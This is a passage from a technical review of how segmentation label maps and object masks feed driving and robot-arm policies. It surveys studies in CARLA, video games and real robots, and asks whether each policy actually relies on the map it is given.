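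Müller and colleagues transferred a driving policy from the CARLA simulator to a one-fifth-scale truck. They trained the segmentation network on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs from dozens of cities, and used the same network in the simulator and outdoors. The policy therefore learned from maps with realistic mistakes. It trained on 28 hours of simulated driving by an expert program. It used each two-class map and a command to predict the directions of two waypoints, 5 and 20 metres ahead.

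Outdoors, the truck had to follow 10 to 50 metres of road from each of 11 starting points. It succeeded in 82% of the trials, and in all of them when the training data included randomly altered images. The best policy working from colour images succeeded in three of the 11 trials (27%). That policy also predicted waypoints, so the difference comes from the input, although 11 trials is a small number. Predicting waypoints helped as well, since a version that went straight from the map to steering and throttle drove poorly in simulation, even in the town where it had trained.

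On three longer routes totalling 2.8 kilometres, the truck missed four of 23 turns at the first attempt and once got stuck with two wheels on the kerb. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that real cars would also need information about lane markings, signs, traffic lights and other road users. They propose adding this information to the map or passing it to the policy separately. Adding it to the map is better for the engineer, because it would then appear on the screen.

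### Which classes a driving policy needs

Two classes were enough for following an empty road. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* examines how many classes a car needs in town. Its policies learned to imitate CARLA's autopilot from about 10 hours of driving. The researchers tested them in a town and weather that were not in the training data, with 0, 65 or 220 other vehicles and pedestrians. A trip counted as a success if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

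The researchers used the simulator's perfect label maps in the first experiment to keep out segmentation errors. They started with 14 classes: road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, green light, red light, pavement, building, fence, pole, vegetation, wall, traffic sign and "other". Keeping only the first seven and merging the rest improved driving at every level of traffic. The policy with 14 classes drove more timidly and ran out of time more often. The researchers suggest that fine detail in fences and vegetation makes it harder for a policy to pick out the features that remain useful in a new town.

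Dropping pavement as well, which left six classes, made little difference in empty streets and ordinary traffic. The pattern held when a trained segmentation network supplied the maps, and six classes always did at least as well as 14. The researchers then merged lane markings into road. Every pixel was still labelled correctly, in the sense that a lane marking is part of the road, but overall success fell from 67% to 29%.

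Using more classes sometimes works better. Hong and colleagues' robot had 0.7 collisions per minute in a cluttered hallway with a handful of broad classes, such as "wall" and "obstacle", and 0.1 with 27 specific ones. They credit the richer context. This may not conflict with the finding that fewer classes help, since a robot that learns by trial and error over five million simulated frames has more chance to find out which details matter than one that imitates 10 hours of recordings. The tasks were also quite different, and the hallway result comes from a single place.

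Most of the driving paper is about what labelling costs. A person needs roughly 300 seconds per class to outline objects precisely in one image, and about 20 seconds to mark them coarsely. These are estimates, because the simulator had in fact supplied the labels for nothing. For 1,600 images and six classes, precise labelling takes

1,600 × 6 × 300 seconds = 800 hours

and coarse labelling takes about 50. Precise labels for 6,400 images with 14 classes would take around 7,500 hours. Going from 6,400 precisely labelled images to 1,600 made no significant difference to the driving, and going down to 400 made it only slightly worse.

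For the coarse version, the researchers combined a network that segments road and lane markings with one that draws boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The system paints each box onto the map as a solid rectangle, so the pedestrian at the kerb would lose their outline and any hint of which way they are facing. In traffic, cars using these maps did better than cars using precise outlines. This driving task did not require details that an engineer could see in a precise mask, such as the person leaning forward.

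The researchers trained the coarse-map policy five times, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the training data. Mean success was 58%. An image-based policy with a similar architecture, trained on the same recordings, averaged 25.6%, and its best run did twice as well as its worst. The coarse-map policy's lead was much smaller over a copy of the image-based policy released by its original developers, who had trained it on their own unpublished dataset. In new weather, that copy completed 71%, 59% and 31% of trips in empty, regular and dense traffic, compared with 79%, 71% and 32% for the best coarse-map policy. The best policy with precise outlines completed 29% in dense traffic, slightly below the released copy, although the paper states that its models were better in every setting. All the policies did poorly in dense traffic, where even the autopilot they were trained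 to imitate completed only 45% of trips.

### What retraining leaves open

In the class experiment, the researchers trained a new policy for each list of classes, and each policy learned to drive with the classes it had. The experiment is therefore evidence that this training method needs lane markings, but not pavement, to learn the task. It doesn't show which classes a given policy relies on.

The policy with seven classes may have used the edge of the pavement to keep its distance from the kerb. A new policy trained without the pavement class can learn to do the same from the edge of the road, which is in the same place on the map. The success rate would hardly change, even if the first policy had always relied on the pavement pixels. So the original policy may have depended heavily on a class even if retraining without it barely changes the score.

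The six-class policy seems to use the lane markings. If it ignored the difference between markings and road, it would take the same actions on the five-class maps and still succeed 67% of the time, but a policy trained on those maps succeeded 29% of the time. Training could instead have missed a good solution, but that seems much less likely because the five runs of the coarse-map policy all scored between 55% and 61%.

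That still doesn't show how a policy uses markings at a particular moment. A policy would do worse without them whether it used them only to stay in its lane or also to brake for the stripes of a crossing. To find out which, the engineer would have to keep one six-class policy fixed, relabel the stripes as road in its input, and see whether it still brakes.

### A planner with a readable formula

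Another way to find out how a system uses its map is to replace the learned policy with a formula that people can read. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas et al., 2020) does this for a self-driving car that senses the street with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The car's network produces a semantic occupancy map, a bird's-eye-view map that holds probabilities instead of firm labels. For each 0.4 by 0.4 metre cell, the map gives the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian is there now and at every half-second over the next five seconds. It divides vehicles into subclasses such as parked, oncoming and on a conflicting lane, and it includes layers for road users that may be hidden from view.

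The planner generates a set of possible paths, gives each a cost and picks the cheapest. The part of the cost that comes from the occupancy map is

cost = Σ Σ [ w(c) · o(c, t, 0) + u(c) · o(c, t, λ) · v(t) ]

where the sums run over times t and classes c. The term o(c, t, λ) is the highest probability of class c in any cell that the car would touch at time t if it were wider by a safety margin λ. The car's speed at that time is v(t), and w(c) and u(c) are weights that the system learns. The first term penalises driving where something may be, and the second penalises driving fast near it. Other terms cover traffic rules, comfort and progress along the route. In training, the system adjusts its parameters so that the path a human driver took costs less than the alternatives, especially those that end in a collision.

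Invented numbers can illustrate the calculation for the pedestrian at the kerb. Suppose w is 50 and u is 1, and consider only the moment two seconds ahead. If the car carries on at 10 metres per second, it touches a cell with a 30% chance of containing the pedestrian, and the highest probability within the margin is 40%. The cost is 50 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 × 10, or 19. If the car brakes to 2 metres per second, it will not have travelled as far, so the probabilities are 2% and 10% and the cost is 1.2. Braking adds 6 for discomfort and lost progress, which brings its total to 7.2, so the planner brakes. The engineer can then set the pedestrian layer to zero and recalculate. The cost is now 6 for braking and 0 for carrying on, so the planner would not have braked without that layer.

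The formula takes only the highest probability for each class and time, so the engineer can point to the one cell on the map that determines each term, which is close to what the engineer wanted from the start. Even a 10% chance of a pedestrian raises the cost of driving past at speed, whereas many systems discard an object when the detector's confidence falls below a threshold.

The explanation has its own limits. The planner also receives a detailed street map, the route, the state of the traffic lights and the car's motion, so a stop at a red light would show up in a different term of the formula. The formula doesn't explain why the network put 30% in that cell. Sadat and colleagues trained the network and the planner together, which may lead to leakage. Their comparison suggests that training the two separately would have only slightly increased the share of paths that hit another road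 user within five seconds, from 1.78% to 1.96%.

Readability did not reduce safety in their tests. An earlier planner that predicted its costs directly from internal features, with object detection as a side task, had a collision rate of 5.22%. Sadat and colleagues point out that such a planner can plan without using its own detections. All these figures come from open-loop tests. The team also ran a closed-loop simulation of 80 difficult scenes, in which one or two vehicles emerged from hidden positions and did not give way. The system collided in 9.8% of the runs, compared with 18.5% for a version that predicted a separate path for each road user. Unfortunately, the closed-loop test did not include a planner with unreadable costs.

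### Robot arms

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Video2Policy*, turned internet videos of people handling objects into simulated tasks, and trained a general lifting policy on successful attempts at 100 of them. On the real robot arm, the policy's only visual input was a mask of the object from Segment Anything Model 2. It also received the position of the arm's end and the state of the gripper. A person clicked on the object in the first frame, which determined which object the arm reached for.

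In simulation, the policy lifted new objects in 72% of attempts. On the real arm, it succeeded in 47%, with 50% for a computer mouse, 50% for a piece of bread and 40% for a cup. The simulated objects had included no bread and nothing so soft, but Ye and colleagues think the mask and the bread's large surface made it easier to lift. They attribute the cup's lower score to its slippery surface. A mask doesn't represent slipperiness, so the policy could not have gripped a slippery cup differently from a rough one of the same shape, at least until the gripper's own readings changed. Ye and colleagues did not test a colour-image policy on the real arm, so it's hard to say how much the mask helped or hurt overall.

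A label map between the camera and the policy makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. *SLIM* (2025), which describes a four-legged robot with an arm, gives the policy predicted masks and depth maps, and reports that in practice this helped separate perception errors from policy errors. If the robot misses a basket that the map shows in the right place, retraining the segmentation network is unlikely to help.

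Some recent designs are harder to classify. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over holding a retractor, the tool that keeps an incision open during surgery. The system uses SAM 3 to find the retractor from a text prompt, then passes masked images to π0, a pretrained VLA that normally receives full camera images. If a masked image keeps the camera's colours inside the outline, the policy can still respond to glare or blood on the metal, so the guarantee covers only what lies outside the mask.

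### How common the design is now

Policies that take only the label map as input are common in research on simulated driving, particularly with reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls segmentation "widely adopted" as part of the input to reinforcement-learning driving policies, but some of the systems it covers use a segmentation network's internal features instead of the label map. No comparable review is available for robots in general or for cars on sale, so the design's overall share is unknown.

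The recent versions differ mainly in how the policy receives the route. *DriveMind* (2025) and *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) both combine a bird's-eye-view map with the car's speed and steering and a list of upcoming waypoints. *CaRL* (2025) draws the route into the map as an extra layer, where an engineer can see it. Its policy did not learn to choose a lane for itself until the drawn route was limited to intersections. *InDRiVE* (2025) omits the route and gives its policy only a front-view label map. However, its simulated car can slow only by coasting, not by braking, so it would be a poor subject for the engineer's question.

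All of these studies were done in simulators, and they often use the simulator's perfect label map instead of a segmentation network. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) says it does this to simplify perception and focus on how the policy learns. Its map has colours for the road, lane boundaries, the planned route and everything else, so a pedestrian would be part of the background.

Recent work on real vehicles still follows two approaches from 2018. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) follows that of Müller and colleagues and runs simulated and real camera images through the same segmentation pipeline, so that the policy receives only the resulting bird's-eye-view map. *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the approach of Hong and colleagues. Its policy learns in a simulator that generates semantic maps directly, and on the real vehicle a separate network builds matching maps from cameras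 and LiDAR. The paper reports that the policy drives in unstructured surroundings without retraining.

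## Policies that see the label map and the camera image

If a network labels a mattress in the lane as road, a policy that receives only the label map cannot detect the mattress. Designers can avoid this by also giving the policy the camera image, but they lose the guarantee that identical maps lead to identical actions.

### How a mask reaches the policy

The simplest method is to stack the mask on the image. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and the mask adds a fourth, which is 1 inside the object and 0 outside. (A map with several classes needs a channel for each.) The policy's first convolution then computes

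y = Σ w · x + Σ v · m

where x is the image, m is the mask, and w and v are their weights. If v is zero, the mask has no effect on anything the policy does. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ROCKET-1*, start training with v at exactly zero, so that the new channel does not disturb a network pretrained on ordinary images. Their policy therefore begins by ignoring the mask and has to learn to use it.

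Another method paints the mask over the image. Fang, Zhuang and Miao (2026), in *SEVO*, replace each pixel inside the mask with

new pixel = 0.55 × old pixel + 0.45 × yellow

and leave the rest alone. If the pedestrian's sleeve and the tarmac are both dark grey, with red, green and blue values of 60, the sleeve becomes a muddy yellow (148, 148, 33) and the tarmac stays grey. The policy needs no extra channel. It also loses almost nothing of the original picture, since 55% of each old value still shows through the paint.

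*Shadow* (2025) replaces the robot arm's pixels with an opaque segmentation mask in both training and evaluation, leaving the rest of the image visible. The policies did as well as before, in simulation and on real hardware, so they evidently did not need the arm's colours for those tasks.

The mask can also enter deeper in the network, as a prompt. Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, first run the whole image through a pretrained vision network, which turns it into a grid of features. They then compute, for each cell u of the grid,

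s(u) = f(u) + p(u) + Σ m(r, u) · e(r)

where f is the image feature, p encodes the cell's position, m(r, u) is 1 if mask r covers the cell and 0 if it doesn't, and e(r) is a set of numbers that the network learns for that mask. The prompt marks an object without removing any pixels. The grid has only 8 by 8 cells, however, so an engineer looking at a crisp outline on a screen sees far more of the object's shape than the prompt gives the policy.

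With any of these methods, the image remains a second route to the action.

### Two games and three tasks

In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Brady Zhou, Philipp Krähenbühl and Vladlen Koltun used two video games to test whether giving a policy extra maps improves its performance. In Grand Theft Auto V, one policy drove a car through a city and another rode a dirt bike along a rough trail. In the 1990s shooting game Doom, a third policy fought enemies in a labyrinth.

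The games supplied true maps of several kinds: segmentation, depth, optical flow and, in Grand Theft Auto, the colour of each surface with the lighting removed. The researchers stacked these on the image as channels. The two driving policies learned to imitate the game's autopilot from about three and a half hours of driving on 100 routes, which averaged 250 metres. The researchers then tested them on 40 routes in other parts of the game world, where a trip succeeded if the vehicle came within five metres of its goal undamaged. The Doom policy learned from 50 million frames of its own play, and its score was the number of enemies it killed.

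With all the true maps, the success rate roughly doubled on both driving tasks, and the Doom score rose by more than 20%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with predicted maps to see how much the results depended on perfect ones. A small network computed the maps from the current and previous camera frames, and the policies still did significantly better than those that received only the image. To check whether this was due to the larger network or the additional frame, the researchers trained an "unsupervised" version with the same structure, which learned only from the autopilot's driving, not from correct maps. It needed about ten times as much driving data to match the version with predicted maps. The advantage therefore seems to come from what the network learned from the correct maps, such as what a road looks like.

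The advantage disappeared on routes the policies had practised. In town, the success rate was 97% for the unsupervised version, 100% with predicted maps and 97% with true ones. On the trail, the rates were 100%, 94% and 98%. All the policies could fit the training data, and the maps helped them drive in places they had not seen.

The doubling comes from all the maps together, so segmentation accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers added one kind of map at a time, segmentation and depth helped most, optical flow and surface colour helped less, and no single kind did as well as the full set. The researchers point out that segmentation outlines the drivable area, which can be hard to make out in a raw image of a city, and that depth gives the distance to an obstacle directly. Their segmentation input also included the boundaries between individual objects, which an ordinary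 label map lacks.

### What the improvement says about the policy

The higher scores on new routes are decent evidence that the trained policies used the maps in some way, because a policy that ignored them should have scored like an image-only policy. The scores don't show which class mattered, or whether any particular steering decision depended on the map. On the practised routes, they don't show that the policies used the maps at all, since a policy could do almost perfectly without them. This doubt doesn't apply to the sole-input policies in *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, which had no image to use instead.

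The driving networks in these experiments chose only the steering angle, while a separate controller tried to hold the car at 25 miles per hour. So none of the policies learned to brake for a pedestrian, with or without a label map. A pedestrian's mask could at most have helped the car steer around the person. The researchers also did not report testing a trained policy with a wrong label map or one from a different scene.

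### Masks as guidance for robot arms

Qi and Yang compared several ways of using masks on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task. The masks marked objects such as a can and the place to put it. They trained all the policies in tidy scenes, then tested them with the objects in new positions or with added clutter. In one task, an obstacle that no mask covered stood between the can and its destination.

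| What the policy receives | Average success, new positions | Average success, clutter | Can with obstacle, clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked regions of the image only | 8.1% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Masked regions of a 3D scan only | 28.6% | 16.4% | 3% |
| Whole image, no masks | 50.7% | 41.0% | 52% |
| Whole image with masks stacked on it | 55.9% | 36.8% | 3% |
| Whole image with masks as prompts | 60.7% | 59.7% | 80% |

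Policies that saw only the masked regions, which included the robot's arm, failed the obstacle task almost completely because the obstacle was missing from their input. But removing the background sometimes works better. When the task was only to place a cube in a new position, the policy with the filtered 3D scan succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 54% for the policy with prompts.

The policy with stacked masks received the whole image, including the obstacle, and succeeded in 77% of attempts at the obstacle task without clutter. With clutter it succeeded in only 3%, far below the policy without masks. It may have relied so heavily on the masks that it made poor use of the rest of the image. It may also have been more sensitive to bad masks, since all the policies that used masks were trained with perfect ones from the simulator and then tested with predicted ones. Testing the same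 trained policy with perfect masks in the cluttered scenes would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Another of their experiments shows information reaching the policy through the image, the second route. In a simulated kitchen, a green light on the stove meant that the robot should take the pot off, and a red light meant that it should put butter in the pot. No mask covered the light. The policy with prompts did the right thing in 88% of attempts under the green light and 71% under the red. A policy that ignored the light would choose each behaviour at the same rate under both colours, so its two success rates could add up to at most 100%. These add up to 159%, so the policy must have used the light. Someone watching only the masks could not have told why the robot's behaviour changed.

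Qi and Yang also used the masks to alter the training images for this experiment. They filled the masked objects with random colours, to discourage the policy from relying on an object's colour, but left the stove light unchanged. This can help even if the policy never receives a mask. On a tool-pulling task with clutter and new object colours, a policy trained on such images succeeded in 34% of attempts without masks as input, compared with 38% for the version with prompts. When the random colours covered the whole image, a policy without masks scored zero. The paper's text and table disagree about the figures for another task in the same comparison, so these results deserve some caution. Much of the benefit of a mask can come from training, in which case seeing the mask on a screen does little to explain the finished policy.

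Qi and Yang tested versions without useful masks, one with masks that covered the entire frame and another with no prompts. The full version did best on all three tasks. But they trained each version separately, so the comparison, like the retraining of driving policies with fewer classes, doesn't show how the full version would perform if it lost its masks after training. In the main tests, the predicted masks were sometimes visibly misaligned with the objects, but Qi and Yang acknowledge that this doesn't establish robustness to deliberately corrupted masks.

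### The yellow bottle

Fang and colleagues worked with a real robot and a transparent water bottle, which blends into whatever is behind it. The YOLO detector found the bottle, and their software colored it yellow in the images, both in the recorded demonstrations and when the robot worked by itself. They also lit the scene with a red lamp and varied the backgrounds while recording. They trained two policies this way: ACT, a fairly small network whose weights were all trainable, and SmolVLA, a VLA whose vision network stayed fixed.

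With the full system, ACT succeeded in 90% of trials and SmolVLA in 79%, compared with 87% and 76% without the yellow overlay. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. The overlay seems to have mattered more when the recordings had unvaried backgrounds and no red lamp, raising ACT's success rate from 63% to 75% and SmolVLA's from 51% to 61%. This agrees with the video game results, where the maps helped policies cope with places they had not trained in. Varied recordings provide much of the same benefit, and Fang and colleagues rank them as the most important part of their system.

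They nevertheless claim that the policy "anchors on the yellow mask", and describe the overlay as a safety gate that keeps the arm still until YOLO detects a bottle. They have some evidence for this. The robot could pick up bottles of brands and shapes that were not in the recordings. Policies without the overlay also grasped other reflective objects, which suggests that the overlay helped restrict the policy to bottles. The human operator had always waited for the yellow to appear before moving the arm, so the policy could have learned that connection.

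The yellow appeared on a bottle, so a policy that responded to the way a bottle glints under a red lamp would fit the recordings nearly as well as one that responded to the yellow. Such a policy could respond to new brands of bottle too, since they also glint. The arm stayed still in front of empty scenes, but Fang and colleagues report this for all their conditions, apparently including those without the overlay.

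They report no trials of a policy trained with an overlay in which the overlay was missing or misplaced. This would be easy to test by turning off the overlay while the bottle is in front of the robot, or by putting the yellow overlay on a mug instead of the bottle. If the arm still reaches for the bottle, the overlay isn't working as a safety gate.

### Masks as instructions

When three identical cups stand on a table, a mask over the middle one shows the policy which cup the user wants. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) classes such masks as a form of "affordance", a representation that marks where and how a robot can act on an object. The second route, through the camera image, is less of a problem here, because the policy can't identify the right cup from the image alone.

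ROCKET-1, a software agent that plays the video game Minecraft, uses masks this way. A vision-language model points at an object, and Segment Anything Model 2 turns the point into a mask and tracks the object from frame to frame. The policy receives the image, the mask and a code for the type of action, such as "mine" or "approach". Cai and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each of 12 tasks. It succeeded in 82% of attempts on average, and in 95% when a skilled player pointed at the objects instead of the model. The best of three earlier agents, which followed text instructions, succeeded in 19%.

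Cai and colleagues also tested, in effect, how well the agent performs when masks are missing. Without tracking, the agent received a mask only when the vision-language model supplied one. With a mask every third frame, it succeeded in 84% of attempts to hunt a sheep in the right-hand pen and 82% of attempts to mine an emerald. With a mask every 30th frame, or every second and a half, success fell to 0% and 3%. When the best tracker filled in the missing masks, success rose to 91% and 78%.

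The agent clearly needed frequent masks, but part of the failure may have been due to unfamiliar input. During training, Cai and colleagues hid each mask with a probability of 75%, because they worried that the policy would depend on masks too much and fail to remember its target. Even so, the chance of 29 hidden masks in a row was only

0.75²⁹ ≈ 0.0002

so the policy had hardly ever practised with gaps that long. The results also give only success rates. They don't show whether the agent stood still without a mask or went after the nearest sheep, and Cai and colleagues did not report giving it a mask of the wrong animal.

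### A test with wrong masks

Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried wrong masks in *Vision Guided Target Conditioned Control for Autonomous Excavation*. Before moving on to a simulated excavator, they trained a simulated arm to pick up whichever of four blocks was marked by a mask. They compared two sets of 200 demonstrations. In one set, each scene came with a single target, so a policy could memorise which block went with which scene and make little use of the mask. The other set had 50 scenes, each with four demonstrations for different targets, so the starting image was nearly the same in all four but the right action changed with the mask.

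With correct masks, the policy trained on single targets succeeded in 63% of attempts, and the policy trained on the paired scenes succeeded in 96%. A policy without masks succeeded in 4%, below the 25% expected from grasping a block at random. One likely reason is that a network trained to produce four different movements for the same picture produces a movement in between, which reaches none of the blocks.

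Zhao and colleagues then gave the paired policy faulty masks. It picked up the original target in 2% of attempts with a blank mask, 1% with a random one and 0% with a mismatched one. These are by far the clearest results in this group of studies, and they show that the policy needed the right mask to fetch the right block. (The paper mentions 50 attempts per setting, which cannot produce a figure of 1% or 63%, so the actual number is unclear. The differences are too large for this to matter much.)

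The scores count only the original target. When the mask pointed to another block, the arm may have picked up that block, which would be strong evidence that it followed the mask, or it may have picked up nothing. Hong and colleagues do provide this kind of evidence, because their robot chased a chair once they had labelled it "target".

The excavator results show that an ordinary score may not show whether a policy uses its mask. For a single scoop, the policy without a mask delivered 418 kilograms of soil on average, and the policy trained on paired scenes delivered 405. The mask made a difference when the machine had to dig in different places. When the task was to clear a whole pile, with a new target for each scoop, the policy trained on paired scenes removed 76.8% of the pile, compared with 27.4% for the policy trained on single targets and 15.7% for the one without a mask.

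*MaskHarness-WAM* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) checks masks to stop wrong ones from reaching the policy. In its experiments, a real two-armed robot has to move identical blocks or test tubes in a given order. SAM 3 proposes a mask for the next object, and a vision-language model uses the mask drawn over the camera image to check that it covers the right object, such as the third tube from the left. If it doesn't, the system observes the scene again and makes a new mask. The robot completed the whole sequence in at least 84% of trials across the main settings.

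A person could make the same check, which is a practical advantage of using masks as instructions. But the check is meant to keep wrong masks from reaching the policy, so the high success rate is little evidence of how the policy would respond to one. An observer can learn from the mask only which tube the robot is supposed to move. The policy receives the mask once for each burst of movement and takes everything else from the cameras, so an observer can't use the mask to work out why the arm swerved or knocked over the tube next to it.

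A label map of a street is a description of the scene, not an instruction to the car. The segmentation network computes the map from the image, so each image has only one correct map, and Zhao and colleagues' pairing can't be copied directly. The engineer could record the same crossing with and without a pedestrian, which would discourage the policy from braking for the stripes. But the pedestrian would be in both the image and the map or in neither, so a car that braked correctly could be using either input. To find out which, the engineer has to erase the pedestrian from the map and leave the image unchanged, much as researchers have set the structured inputs of some driving planners to zero.

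## Label maps decoded from a policy's internal features

The car computes its action from the policy's internal features rather than from the label map decoded from them, so erasing a pedestrian from the map would not change how the car drives. The map can explain the action only if both depend on the same parts of those features.

### One encoder with two heads

In the usual design, two small networks, called heads, work side by side on the encoder's features h. One turns them into a label map and the other into an action. Designers train all three parts together on frames that come with both an expert's action and a correct label map. Training reduces the joint loss

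L = L_action + λ L_segmentation

where L_action measures how far the action is from the expert's, L_segmentation is the labelling loss averaged over pixels, and λ sets how much labelling errors count. With λ at zero, the system learns only to drive.

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. If E, π and D stand for the weights of the encoder, the action head and the map head, the gradients are

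encoder: ∂L_action/∂E + λ ∂L_segmentation/∂E

action head: ∂L_action/∂π

map head: λ ∂L_segmentation/∂D

The segmentation loss contributes to the encoder's gradient, and so changes the features, but not to the action head's gradient. Increasing the loss's weight, λ, usually produces a better map, but it doesn't directly train the action head to use the same features as the map head.

A toy version of the street scene shows how the two can come apart. Suppose h consists of just two numbers: p is 1 if a pedestrian stands at the kerb, and s is 1 if the road has white stripes. The map head draws a pedestrian whenever p is 1. The action head brakes with a force of

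b = u·p + v·s

where u and v are its weights. If the recordings show pedestrians only at crossings and crossings only with pedestrians, p and s are always equal, and any weights that add up to 1 match the expert perfectly. With u = 1 and v = 0, the car brakes for people. With u = 0 and v = 1, it brakes for stripes and drives past a person on a plain stretch of road. With both at 0.5, it brakes half as hard as it should for that person. All three cars have the same loss and draw the same perfect map.

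Real recordings contain exceptions, such as pedestrians away from crossings, and each one counts against the car that brakes for crosswalk stripes. Adding more frames of such pedestrians would therefore help much more than increasing λ.

Real features also contain far more than two numbers. If h has 256 numbers and the action has two, steering and acceleration, then h can change in at least 254 independent directions without affecting the output of a linear action head. The same is true of a nonlinear head for small changes. The map head can read any of these directions.

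### A driving agent that draws a map

Chen, Li and Tomizuka, in *Interpretable End-to-End Urban Autonomous Driving With Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a driving agent for the CARLA simulator that decodes a map from its internal state, and offered the map as an explanation of the agent's behaviour. The agent receives two images of 64 by 64 pixels, one from a front camera and one showing the LiDAR points from above with the planned route drawn in. A network combines them with earlier observations and actions into a latent state, 288 numbers that summarise the current situation. One network chooses the action from this state. Other networks use the same state to reconstruct the two sensor images and to draw a bird's-eye-view map, which shows the drivable area, lane markings and route, with other road users as green boxes and the agent's own car as a red one.

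The agent trained by reinforcement learning in a town with about six kilometres of road and 100 other vehicles. CARLA supplied correct label maps during training, but at test time the agent had only its sensors.

To measure interpretability, Chen and colleagues compared the colours of the decoded maps with those of the correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.032, which they describe as high accuracy. But this average gives little weight to other cars. Each map has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 colour values. Suppose a nearby car covers 18 pixels, in pure green on a black road. If the decoded map leaves the car out altogether, the average error rises by

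18 / 12,288 ≈ 0.0015

so a map could miss the one car that matters and still score well. An overlap score for vehicles alone would have been more useful.

The decoded maps also showed the road layout accurately, although Chen and colleagues point out that nothing in the sensor images directly indicates whether the car is at an intersection or a roundabout. They describe only one town, so the network may have learned to recognise places and recall their road layouts. That could help the agent drive in the same town, but the map would be a poor guide to what the agent can perceive elsewhere.

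The paper discusses two crashes in which the decoded map was wrong. In one, the agent hit a vehicle at an intersection, but the map showed no vehicle there. The researchers suggest that low resolution caused this, since the vehicle is hardly visible in the camera image. In the other, the agent hit a vehicle that was partly in the agent's lane, but the map showed the other vehicle entirely in its own lane. They think this happened because vehicles in the training data almost always kept to their lanes.

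These diagnoses are plausible, but a wrong map can mean either that the features lacked the information or that the map head failed to decode it. The map head was trained on the same data, in which cars rarely strayed, so it may have drawn the car where cars usually are even though the latent state held the right position.

Chen and colleagues report no test of whether the agent's actions depend on what the map shows. For example, they did not alter the latent state until a green box disappeared and check whether the agent still braked. Like the full version, a version trained without any map drove far better than four standard reinforcement-learning methods, most of which hardly worked, so the agent didn't need to learn to draw maps to beat those methods. A third version, a sole-input design that received only the correct map, also did well.

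The experiments support the statement in the paper's conclusion that the framework "does not provide any intuition about how it makes the decisions". The abstract's claim of a "better explanation of how the car reasons about the driving environment" is less careful.

### Masks as training tasks

Many later designs use segmentation mainly to improve the features. NEAT, a driving system from 2021, uses the same compact features to predict both a class and an offset towards the next waypoint for any point on the ground around the car. PRIX, a camera-only planner from 2025, also adds auxiliary losses to its planning loss. Both systems plan the path from shared features, so a correct class at a point doesn't show that the class affected the path.

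In *GIFT*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a policy its own predictions helps. They added three training tasks to robot policies. The first aligns the policy's features with those of a network specialised for 3D geometry. The second predicts the positions of the relevant objects and the gripper's position relative to them, and the third predicts a mask of the object or region that the instruction refers to. Their preliminary system, PokeVLA, combined the geometry task with the mask task.

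In GIFT's default version, the action head receives none of these predictions. The policy can run without the extra heads after training, so the mask is only a side output. In the "injection" version, the action head also receives the features from which the mask and positions are decoded.

Zheng and colleagues applied the default version to one VLA and two world-action models, which are policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, success rose by only 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, from baselines of about 97%. The gains were larger on LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as the camera angle, lighting and object layout without further training the policies. The VLA improved from 75.0% to 79.6%, and the world-action models improved from 60.0% to 72.6% and from 82.6% to 87.8%. For the VLA, 0.7 points of the gain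 came from a different action head and the other 3.9 from the extra tasks. In the video game experiments, the maps also helped most in places where the policies had not practised.

These are good results for segmentation as part of a training package, though all three tasks contributed to them. The injection versions did worse, so designers who care mostly about success rates have a reason to keep the mask away from the action head, even though engineers learn least about the action from that arrangement. The higher scores show that the extra training made the features more useful for control, but not that the arm goes wherever the mask is on a particular attempt.

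*Mask World Model* (Lou, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives masks a larger part in training. A network first learns to predict, from four camera frames and an instruction, future masks of the robot and the objects it handles. An action network then learns to produce movements from the predictor's internal features. This second stage trains both networks, using only the action error as the loss. The finished robot needs only camera images. It succeeded in 98.3% of attempts on LIBERO, 68.3% on six tasks from RLBench, another simulated benchmark, and 67.5% on four tasks with a real arm.

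Lou and colleagues describe mask prediction as a "geometric information bottleneck" that filters out texture and lighting. This filtering would be guaranteed if the masks were the policy's only input. Here the policy reads the features of a network that has seen the full colour images, so colour and lighting can still reach the action. The first stage discourages this, since details such as the shade of a tablecloth are of little use for predicting masks. Lou and colleagues also report that their robot coped better with changed backgrounds, lighting and object colours, which supports the weaker claim that their training makes the policy less sensitive to appearance.

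The second stage drops the mask loss, so training no longer keeps the features suitable for drawing masks. An engineer who attached the original mask decoder to the finished policy might get a poor map even if the robot works well.

In all these systems, the action depends on features that the map head shares or once shared. Even GIFT's injection version passes on the features behind the mask, not the finished mask. Sadat and colleagues' planner differs because its cost formula uses the occupancy map itself. At the other extreme, Colley and colleagues added overlays to finished footage, where the car's actions depended on neither the map nor the features behind it.

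### Probes

Engineers usually use a probe to find out what information a policy's features contain when the policy was not trained to output a label map. They freeze the policy, run it on scenes with known properties, record its features and train a small model to predict those properties from the features.

Unlike a map head, a probe has no effect on the policy, so any information it decodes was already in the features. With joint training, the segmentation loss may have put the pedestrian's outline into the features even if the action head never needed it. But a sufficiently powerful probe can itself compute a property from raw detail in the features, much as a segmentation network does from pixels, so researchers often use linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the features.

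Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, applied linear probes to OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters. They wanted to recover simple statements such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the robot has grasped the bowl". Each probe computes

ŷ = σ(Wh + b)

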